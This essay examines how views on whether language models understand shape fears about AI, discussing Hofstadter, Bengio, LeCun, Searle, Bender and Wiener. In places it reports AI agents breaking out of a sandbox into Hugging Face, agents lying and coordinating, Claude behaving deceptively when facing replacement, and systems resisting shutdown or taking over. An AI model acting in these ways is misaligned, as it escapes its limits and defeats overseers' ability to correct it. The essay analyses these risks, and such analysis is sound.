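The last step, from thinking to consciousness, needs an argument that Hofstadter didn't give in the interview, but his fear doesn't depend on that step. He said GPT-4 knew far more than he did and could do in a second what took him an hour. It still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he thought that might change very soon. He had once expected to wait hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind. Now part of him said five years, part of him said 20, and part of him had no idea.

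Hofstadter feared above all that something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches would eclipse humanity. He wasn't sure that AI systems would destroy us, but said it was "certainly conceivable", without explaining how or why they would do it. Much of what he described was closer to humiliation than to attack. He felt "extremely inferior", and it almost seemed to him that people deserved to be overtaken because they forget things and contradict themselves all the time. He also said it might be all right if AI took over gradually, across hundreds of years, so a good part of his terror was about the speed of the change.

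### Already terrified in 2014

Hofstadter had said much of this before the interview, which some readers took for a conversion. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy with him and later co-wrote the 2022 survey of the debate over understanding, went with him to a meeting at Google in May 2014. He told about 20 engineers there, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell described the meeting in a book five years later.

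EMI, a program that composed music in the style of dead composers, had frightened Hofstadter most. At the Eastman School of Music he had asked an audience to listen to two mazurkas and say which was by Chopin and which by EMI. Many of the faculty guessed wrong. He told Mitchell that if a small chip could trivialize a mind like Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." Mitchell concluded that he was worried that creativity, and perhaps even consciousness, would turn out to be too easy to produce, rather than that AI would become too clever or malicious.

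That fear is about what people are, and Hofstadter could have it about a machine that never harmed anyone. But in 2014 he also mentioned a fear that AI would surpass people. He strongly doubted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that AI would improve itself beyond human intelligence, but admitted that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timescale, and he didn't want his children to be "left in the dust". In 2023 he used the same phrase about the entire human race and added "soon".

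Hofstadter had known for at least nine years what he would be afraid of, and in 2023 it mainly seemed nearer. This makes his reversal smaller than it first appears. His 2022 essay also suggests that he wasn't simply seeing what he feared, because he was already frightened when he looked at GPT-3 and found it hollow.

### The Atlantic essay

About ten days after the interview came out, The Atlantic published an essay in which Hofstadter sounded very different. A reader had sent him a text in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). He wrote that these systems had never had any experience outside text, and that treating them as perfectly reliable authorities about the world was "a deep mistake".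 If enough people made that mistake, he warned, they would undermine the idea of truth on which society depends. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes a passage in which he called the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

Hofstadter was therefore alarmed, almost in the same week, both by what models could do and by what they lacked. The two positions mostly fit together, because a system can understand a good deal and still not deserve blind trust. The essay was also about the models of 2023, while in the interview he feared their successors. He didn't mean the essay as a retraction, since that July he told the newspaper columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me".

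Hofstadter's essay and interview conflict in two places. In the essay he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", but in the interview he said randomness was what set his old program apart from ChatGPT. The essay also stressed experience of the real world, whereas in the interview he had asked only whether a system's words track the world. A model trained on text could use words that track the world without having experienced it, and he doesn't seem to have chosen between the two criteria.

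Hofstadter's latest public comment appears to be a letter from 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published it with Hofstadter's permission in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter was answering a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious, one of dozens who had sent him such emails. The chatbot passages they quoted sounded to him like recycled science fiction about conscious robots, and he warned the reader about the Eliza effect. He wrote that being an "I" is about experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy and the fear of death. He found nothing in the email that resembled genuine thinking.

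In 2023 Hofstadter had been willing to say that chatbots had some degree of consciousness, so the letter is a retreat, at least in tone. But he was judging one rather silly kind of text. He didn't mention danger or timing, and he neither repeated nor withdrew his forecast that machines would soon eclipse us.

### What Bengio believed before ChatGPT

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and LeCun. He explained his change of mind in an August 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Until that year, he wrote, he had thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". This comforted him because he expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before it became dangerous. He also took comfort in thinking that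 safety mechanisms were hard to design yet, since the eventual systems would probably look quite different from current ones.

Bengio had already read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman systems whose behavior doesn't match human intentions. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course.

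When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, mostly in the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, which was his own research topic. Within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. The best systems had largely mastered language and could usually produce what he carefully called "the appearance of reasoning". GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

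That counted against Bengio's published view that system 2 reasoning would require ingredients AI still lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might supply them, so he had his own reason to think the remaining gap could close quickly. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio didn't claim that ChatGPT really understands anything, and his forecast didn't require it. Someone who thinks models only imitate reasoning can move their estimate for human-level AI forward by just as many years, provided the imitation can do the same work.

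### Timing, feelings and control

Bengio himself attributes much of his change of mind to timing. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future. He had encountered the arguments about loss of control more than a decade earlier. If he understood Russell's reasoning in 2019 and changed course only when he came to expect the danger sooner, then timing was probably a crux for him.

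But the word "hiding" suggests that the distant date was also an excuse. Bengio told Wiblin that he had been working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such an emotion, and that a stronger one, love of his children, overcame it. In the 2023 essay he wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and the pain of suspecting that one's life's work might be destructive. His first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", according to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, and he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

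These feelings explain why he stopped ignoring the danger, but they aren't evidence that it exists. Bengio more or less agrees. He admits that biases probably still affect his thinking and says he spent some time hoping somebody would give him a reassuring answer. Wiblin objected that people can explain away either side's views by pointing to feelings, since critics say worried researchers have read too much science fiction. Bengio accepted that he has to answer the arguments one by one.

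Bengio's concern also depended on more than a short timetable. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) listed several reasons for concern, including the possibility of superhuman AI within a few years and the advantage of digital machines, a point he credits to Hinton. In the August essay he added that anyone could cheaply turn a harmless model into a malicious one, or a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. After reading the research on AI safety, he also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His argument needs a premise like this last one, because human-level AI in ten years might otherwise be good news.

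### Bengio in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate". He became more optimistic because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would predict and explain without having goals of its own. By April he thought a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably a more likely catastrophe than humans losing control of AI, because he could now see a technical way to keep control.

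Bengio became less afraid of losing control of AI because he thought he had found a solution, not because he expected superintelligence to arrive later. In fact, he said that AI agents had improved exponentially. His estimate of the danger therefore can't depend only on timing.

Bengio sounded much more alarmed in the autumn. On September 11, he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a person did them, referring to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, which Hinton also cites. Five days later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) adds that he considers autonomous agents the central threat. By late November he was telling CBS News much the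 same in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He was optimistic about what researchers could build but alarmed by what companies were building in the meantime.

Some critics think he focuses on future catastrophe at the expense of people AI is hurting now. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a listener, Reisner, who heard him place catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away and complained that he didn't mention how fake videos already affect public debate, or meaningfully address the mental-health crisis among chatbot users. The complaint about his priorities is reasonable, but it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong.

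### How far should a surprise move the date?

A small calculation illustrates how both men changed their minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years and a 95% chance that it is much further off, which makes the odds 1 to 19. Then a machine starts conversing sensibly about almost anything. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, they would multiply those odds by how much more likely this would be if human-level AI were near than if it were far off.

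If the surprise is 50 times more likely in the first case, the odds become 50 to 19, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years rises from 5% to 72%. If it is only five times more likely, because fluent conversation might turn out to be a shallow trick, the chance rises to 21%. The dispute over understanding affects this ratio, because people who think a chatbot has ideas will choose a larger one than people who think it recombines text.

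Hofstadter had chosen a small one before. He once wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue had merely shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realized. Anyone could say the same about conversation. But in 2023 he listed a whole series of surprises, including chess, Go, translation and poetry, and small ratios multiply. Four independent surprises, each three times likelier if human-level AI is near, do more than one surprise with a ratio of 50. (The recent ones aren't really independent, since similar neural networks produced most of them.)

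Language models also challenged Hofstadter's theory of how thinking works. He would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he told Kim that it still made no sense to him. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls taking from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference would be the secret of AI. He observes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into it. A forecast of several centuries that rested on this theory was no longer justified, and Hofstadter was right to shorten his.

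Estimating the danger requires a second number. If we ignore the case where human-level AI is far off, the chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years is the chance that such AI arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Raising the first chance from 5% to 72% makes the risk about 14 times larger. If the second chance is 10%, the risk rises from 0.5% to about 7%. If it is one in a thousand, the risk rises from 0.005% to about 0.07%, which most people would not worry about. A good conversation with a chatbot provides almost no evidence about which of these values for the second chance is right.

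An earlier date makes catastrophe more likely in the long run only if people need the lost time to prepare. Both men believe people do, Hofstadter because a gradual handover might be tolerable and Bengio because research on controlling AI is behind.

Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year to beyond where they had started. Anyone alarmed only by the timing should have become less alarmed that autumn.

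Several of the engineers who heard Hofstadter speak at Google in 2014 expected human-level AI within about 30 years. That meant by about 2044, almost exactly the far end of the range Bengio gave in 2023. When Hofstadter said how terrified he was, the audience seemed to Mitchell to be puzzled and perhaps a little embarrassed.

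## Why some who deny understanding see little danger

Hofstadter and Bengio became alarmed when machines seemed to master language earlier than they had expected. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher John Searle both thought that computers lack real understanding, and neither feared that computers would take over. Their arguments have little in common, though people often merge them into one reassurance, that AI is "only a machine".

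LeCun thinks a model trained on text learns too little about the world to match a person's abilities. Searle thought a computer has no desires, so even one far more capable than people would want nothing. A machine that understood the physical world would therefore force LeCun to reconsider, but not Searle. Searle would have to reconsider if a machine became conscious, though LeCun attaches little importance to consciousness.

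### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often compares the data used to train a large language model with what a young child has seen. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or about 100 terabytes. That is nearly all the text freely available on the internet, and a person would need half a million years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, as LeCun assumes, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* gives these figures.

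The child has learned from that data that dropped things fall and that hidden things still exist. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). IT之家 reported in late November that he had repeated the arithmetic and concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

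The comparison shows that the internet's text is less data than it sounds, but not how much text or visual data a learner needs. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so most of the child's 115 terabytes is repetition, whereas people wrote the text because they thought it worth recording. A child born blind receives none of the visual data and still learns how objects behave, through touch and movement. LeCun may therefore be right that a learner needs contact with the world, but the byte counts don't establish it.

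Many models already train on images, but LeCun argues that adding a great deal of video would not solve the problem. Next-token prediction suits text, he says, because a vocabulary is finite and a model can assign a probability to every token that might come next. Nobody can do that for the next second of a video, because the possible futures are "basically an infinite list", as he put it in a debate covered by The Decoder. He added that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years. He proposes an architecture called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which turns a scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. When a glass tips off a table, such a system should predict that it will fall and probably break, without predicting where each splinter will land.

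In a 2026 conversation with Manyika for the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun said the whole idea of training by prediction is that a system can come to understand the underlying structure of its data. Bender and Koller held that text gives a network nothing from which to learn meaning, but LeCun takes the milder view that text teaches a machine something real about a narrow part of the world.

### A debate in which neither man expected doomsday

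In December 2025 Pioneer Works, a cultural center in New York, released a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a group working on Gemini at Google DeepMind. Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025) names Janna Levin, the center's director of sciences, as the moderator. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* records the answers to her quick opening questions. Brown said language models understand meaning, and LeCun said they "sort of" do. LeCun said they were absolutely not conscious, and Brown said probably not. Asked to choose between doomsday and renaissance, LeCun chose renaissance and Brown said "most likely renaissance".

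Brown's best evidence for understanding came from mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's system outscored all but about a dozen human contestants on problems that were not in its training data. He added that researchers can trace the internal circuits a model uses to do arithmetic and algebra, and that nobody programmed those circuits.

LeCun didn't dispute the results, but he thought that needing so much data meant something was missing. Brown answered that learning quickly is different from becoming highly capable. A cat learns to walk in a week, while a human takes a year. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, needed far more games than any grandmaster plays in a lifetime, but it went on to surpass them all. LeCun took the same example as proof that computers are terrible at learning chess.

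Brown has the stronger argument for judging danger, since a machine that learned to break into banks from a billion examples is no less dangerous than one that learned from ten. LeCun's point matters for tasks that a machine can't easily practice many times. A chess program can easily lose a million games against itself, but nobody will let a household robot break a million plates. LeCun predicted on that basis that a language model will never be able to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher.

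LeCun argued that AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes autonomous. He said language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't plan intelligently. Brown was more cautious, citing tests by Anthropic in which its model Claude behaved deceptively when it faced replacement. He said developers would have to train such systems carefully.

Brown therefore credits models with more understanding than LeCun does and still expects a good outcome. He was also more worried than LeCun, as Hinton's argument would predict. But the reasons he gave were that powerful technology calls for more care and that a model had already deceived people in tests. LeCun could accept both reasons and still say that models only "sort of" understand.

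### The machine LeCun wants to build

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a new company building systems with world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has spent much of 2026 arguing that the rest of the industry is on the wrong path. In January he told the New York Times that it was heading for a "dead end", according to New York University's Courant Institute (2026), where he teaches. In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). He called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*).

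If LeCun is right about language models, people have little to fear from them taking over, and AI capable of a catastrophe is less likely to arrive soon. But his company exists to build more capable AI that would overcome those models' limits. In slides from a talk at MIT, reproduced in a forum post titled *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he predicts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". To keep his estimate of the danger low, he must also assume that people can give the more capable systems safe objectives.

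LeCun had a design in mind before he left Meta. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he promised systems that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe" (LeCun, 2024). Such a system would use its world model to predict where each series of actions would lead. It would score the predicted results against an objective, such as clearing a table, and against guardrails, such as not injuring anyone. Then it would carry out the series with the best score. LeCun compares the guardrails to the inhibitions that evolution built into people. In principle, this design has an advantage over a chatbot, whose developers train it to behave well and hope that the training holds in new situations.

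Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio read in 2019, had described the main difficulty years earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his argument. If a system can change *n* features of the world and its objective mentions only *k* of them, optimizing that objective will often push the other *n* − *k* features to extreme values, because the system loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little. If a household's owners care about 100 things and the robot's objective and guardrails cover only ten, the robot will sacrifice any of the other 90 to clear the table two seconds sooner. A better world model makes the robot better at finding such sacrifices and doesn't stop it from making them.

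LeCun thinks engineers can find and fix such problems, as they did with unreliable jet engines. That approach works as long as early failures are small and the machine doesn't resist repair. Russell, like Hinton, expects a sufficiently capable system to resist being switched off. LeCun could add a guardrail against that too, but nobody has tested whether one would work in a system more intelligent than its designers.

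LeCun was just as untroubled when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test software. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but a machine that does exactly what someone asked, with results nobody wanted, is the problem Russell described. OpenAI's engineers had also set an objective and built a barrier, and both proved inadequate. LeCun can reply that his guardrails would be part of the planner instead of a barrier around it, but he would still have to choose safe objectives, and he can't treat that as a routine matter.

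### What the proofs of 2026 count against

LeCun has made several claims about the limits of language models, and the events of 2026 affect them differently. In his boldest claim, which was about intellectual work, he told the Big Technology Podcast that AI executives' prediction of "a country of geniuses in a data center" was "complete BS", adding, "There's absolutely no way." He also said in the debate with Brown that progress in language models was saturating.

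On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

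On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed it was valid.

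Gary Marcus, who shares many of LeCun's doubts, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and argues that current AI couldn't have done it alone. This is a fair correction for anyone who thinks Alpöge got the result from a single request, but it applies less well to the Navier–Stokes result, where agents worked autonomously on a project that people directed. Neither result fits a forecast that there was "absolutely no way" to get genius-level work from a data center, or that progress had nearly stopped.

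The proofs also weaken LeCun's claim that language models can't plan, which he was still making in May 2026, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). To prove a hard theorem, a system has to divide a distant goal into smaller ones and abandon those that lead nowhere. It does this with symbols, and LeCun can say that planning in the physical world is harder. But in the debate he offered reassurance by saying that models can't plan, without limiting the claim to the physical world.

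LeCun's claim about the physical world still holds. In Seoul, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he said that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much less predictable. When Meta's head of AI took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). He had already argued in the debate that language is easier for machines than physical reasoning, so he didn't invent the distinction to explain away the proofs.

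The narrowest claim, that text alone will never be enough, is almost impossible to test on current products. Developers also train models on images and reward them for correct solutions, so a proof by such a model is little evidence of what text alone can achieve. LeCun does have some new evidence. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports on a study that he and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026. They say it shows that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That supports his choice of research direction, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the larger model can do.

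### How far skill with symbols could go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, drew a much more alarming lesson from the Riemann proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making AI better at making AI.

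Success in mathematics may not carry over easily to AI research. A proof checker can reject a bad step cheaply and with certainty, whereas an experiment with a new training method takes time and money and may give an ambiguous result. But LeCun's argument gives little reason to expect models to fail at this research. Inventing a training method is a software task that requires no sense of how plates stack, so a lack of visual experience wouldn't obviously hold a model back.

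LeCun's claims about the physical world hold up best, but they are the least reassuring about catastrophe. A system that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to attack a bank's computers or talk an engineer into handing over a password. Its lack of physical skill would matter after a takeover, because it would still need people to repair power stations and make chips. People could remove that limit by building better robots, and LeCun is among those trying to give machines the necessary skills.

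### Searle's machine that wants nothing

Searle's argument didn't depend on what computers could do, so no theorem would have changed his mind. Searle, who died in late September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025), based it on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up which characters to send back. His answers seem fluent, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, because it also manipulates symbols by rule.

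Searle applied this to the danger of AI in October 2014, when he reviewed two books for The New York Review of Books. Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* argued that people now share a world of information with smart machines. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them. Searle replied to both that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to the magazine.

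Against Bostrom, Searle argued as follows:

1. A computer only manipulates symbols, and doing so doesn't make it conscious.
2. Beliefs, desires and motives are real only in something that is conscious.
3. A superintelligent computer would therefore have no real motives.
4. Without a motive, it can't set out on its own to destroy anyone.

Searle granted that an unconscious computer can fly a plane, and that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. Levine likewise says, in the sympathetic summary *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, that computers are dangerous only if people misuse them. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to worry less about misuse or error.

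Its weak point is step 4, as Searle's own example shows. He denied that IBM's Deep Blue literally played chess against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it wasn't conscious of playing, but Kasparov still lost. As MIRI argued in reply, anyone trapped on a giant chessboard with Deep Blue moving the pieces would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about, not whether it counts as a chess player.

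The mathematician Olle Häggström develops this reply in more detail in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*. He accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and describes how a chess program improves. The program scores each position using a formula with many adjustable numbers. It plays many quick games against versions of itself and keeps the adjustments that win more often. It may end up giving high scores to positions with both rooks on the same file (a column of the board), and so repeatedly move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to.

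Häggström calls this a "z-desire", where the z stands for zombie. The program feels no desire for a column of squares, but its opponent still has to deal with the rooks. He adds that Searle admitted a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. That behavior includes plotting against other people, so Searle couldn't rule out a machine that behaves exactly as a plotter would.

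Searle also argued against a claim Bostrom hadn't made. He wrote about a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, and malice may well require a mind that feels something. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine built to make paperclips, which removes people because they might get in its way. According to MIRI, Bostrom takes no position in his book on whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and in a footnote that mentions Searle he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI's example of harm without malice is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its software efficiently did something its programmers hadn't intended.

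The chess reply shows that a machine can defeat people without having desires in Searle's sense, but it doesn't show that a machine will try to. A chess program favors certain squares because they serve the goal its programmers gave it, and it never learns to threaten its opponent's family because it can only make chess moves. Bostrom's machine needs a far broader picture of the world, including the people who might stop it, and the freedom to act on that picture. Whether a machine will try to defeat people depends on what its builders tell it to pursue and what they let it do. Searle's argument doesn't help in choosing between a dangerous objective and a harmless one, because he holds that a machine with either would want nothing.

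## Why others who deny understanding see a different danger

Searle's computer wants nothing, but a hospital could still let it choose drug doses. Many people who think machines understand little are alarmed for this reason. They expect people to rely on systems that lack the understanding a job requires, and the harm they describe needs neither a hostile machine nor a superintelligent one. It usually happens in four steps:

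1. A system produces fluent text, and people take the fluency as a sign that it understands the subject.
2. They let it make decisions, or follow its advice without much thought.
3. A case arises that calls for the missing understanding, and the system gets it wrong in its usual confident tone.
4. Nobody is checking, so the error does its damage.

### The octopus and the bear

In the best-known illustration, all four steps happen to one person. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

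Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, and A may not live long enough to discover that B wasn't the one replying.

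A had plenty of evidence that B was a good correspondent, but none of it was about bears. A was also supplying more of the meaning than she realized. Bender and Koller point out that people assume anyone producing English means something by it, and then work out a sensible meaning themselves.

The octopus has only observed words, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn what speakers mean by them, however long it listens, and that a sensitive enough test will show that it hasn't.

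Bender and Koller tried A's plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer works as a test. They could answer that the internet, unlike the islanders' chat, is full of advice about bears, and that developers now train models on more than text. Both points are fair, but neither would matter much to A, who needs usable advice whether or not the chatbot knows what a stick is.

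The story's point about evidence has held up better. People still judge a system by ordinary requests, which it handles well, and then rely on it in unusual cases where they can't judge the answer.

### A fault in the machine and a mistake about it

The octopus couldn't help, and A believed that it could. These are separate problems, and either can exist without the other.

In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that one of her students trained to tell photographs with animals from photographs without. It scored well, but it had learned to detect blurry backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers focus on the animal. The network would have had this fault even if nobody had trusted it. Misattribution begins when someone sees the good score and assumes that the network recognizes animals. A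 warning label would correct that belief, but fixing the network would take better training photographs.

In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Mitchell discuss a similar fault in chatbots. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with each new one. He lets it choose first, picks whatever beats its choice, and after a few rounds asks how he keeps winning. As of spring 2025, almost none had given the correct explanation, that they reveal their choice before he makes his. A typical answer was that he must be good at reading robot minds. Mitchell adds that these systems lack metacognition, the awareness of how sure one is of something. A chatbot may not show the hesitation that often warns listeners when a person is out of their depth.

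In her book, Mitchell wrote that her greatest short-term worry was that people would give AI systems too much autonomy without fully knowing their limits. Unlike the octopus argument, this worry is about what people know of a system. Someone who thinks models understand a great deal could share it, because people can misjudge the limits of a highly intelligent system just as easily.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was even less interested in drawing a line between machines that understand and machines that don't. He thought comprehension came in degrees and was built out of many competences. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) he wrote about "competence without comprehension". Natural selection designs wings without knowing anything about flight, and an automatic elevator does a human operator's job without knowing what a floor is. The real danger, he wrote, was that people would overestimate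 how much their new tools comprehend, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence".

By that standard, the more competent a system is at a task, the more authority it can safely have. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't undermine Dennett's warning, though they do count against the prediction that models would stay incompetent. The warning also gives no reason to keep a system from a job it does reliably, however little it comprehends.

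### Can the word "understand" do harm?

Bender puts much more of the blame on how people talk about machines. In 2020 she and Koller complained that researchers described BERT as a model that "understands" how sentences are related. Researchers who use such words in their ordinary sense are exaggerating, and those who mean something technical should define it. Journalists then repeat the words to readers who can't tell which sense the researchers meant.

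By March 2025, when she debated the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, Bender was saying "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that letting people believe there is a mind behind a chatbot sets them up to make bad decisions. She wanted schools, hospitals and courts to refuse machine-made text, which she considered worse than nothing. Bubeck agreed that it isn't great to treat chatbots as people, though he thinks they have some understanding and that it is growing.

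Psychologists can test Bender's claim about vocabulary by describing the same system to people in different words. But people also overtrust machines that nobody describes as having minds. Narayanan gives the example of autopilots. Pilots who suddenly have to take over from one are often confused for a moment. A long record of good performance seems to be enough to make people stop paying attention. Calling a chatbot "automation" would therefore reduce only the trust people place in it because it seems like a person.

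Deflating language can also lead to misattribution. A manager who has heard that a model merely parrots text may see no harm in giving it the company's passwords. Whether a model's answer is "worse than nothing" depends on the alternative. A flawed answer about a rash is worse than a doctor's, but it may be better than none for someone who can't see a doctor, provided the errors are rare and not too serious.

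### Machines that grant wishes

A system doesn't have to be fluent to be dangerous in this way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story about a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a factory official tells him that machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

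Wiener thought machines would grant wishes in the same literal way. An owner who sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. His most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. It has to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would have killed everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country doesn't survive. Russell's objection to LeCun, that an objective leaves out most of what people care about, is a later version of the same idea.

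Wiener also explained why nobody would step in: people would lack understanding as well as the machine. To stop a machine, they must know what it is doing while there is still time, and it may act faster than they can follow. An off switch doesn't help an owner who learns too late that they should have pressed it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense where their limbs are.

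He doesn't fit neatly among people who thought little of machines. He rejected the popular belief that they can't be original, citing a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also compared an advanced machine to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate a less intelligent Roman master. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, which is close to what Hinton says now. More understanding would reduce one danger in his essay and increase the other. A machine that grasped what the factory owner wanted would stop making bottles, but a more intelligent machine would also be harder to command.

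### How a better system can leave more errors

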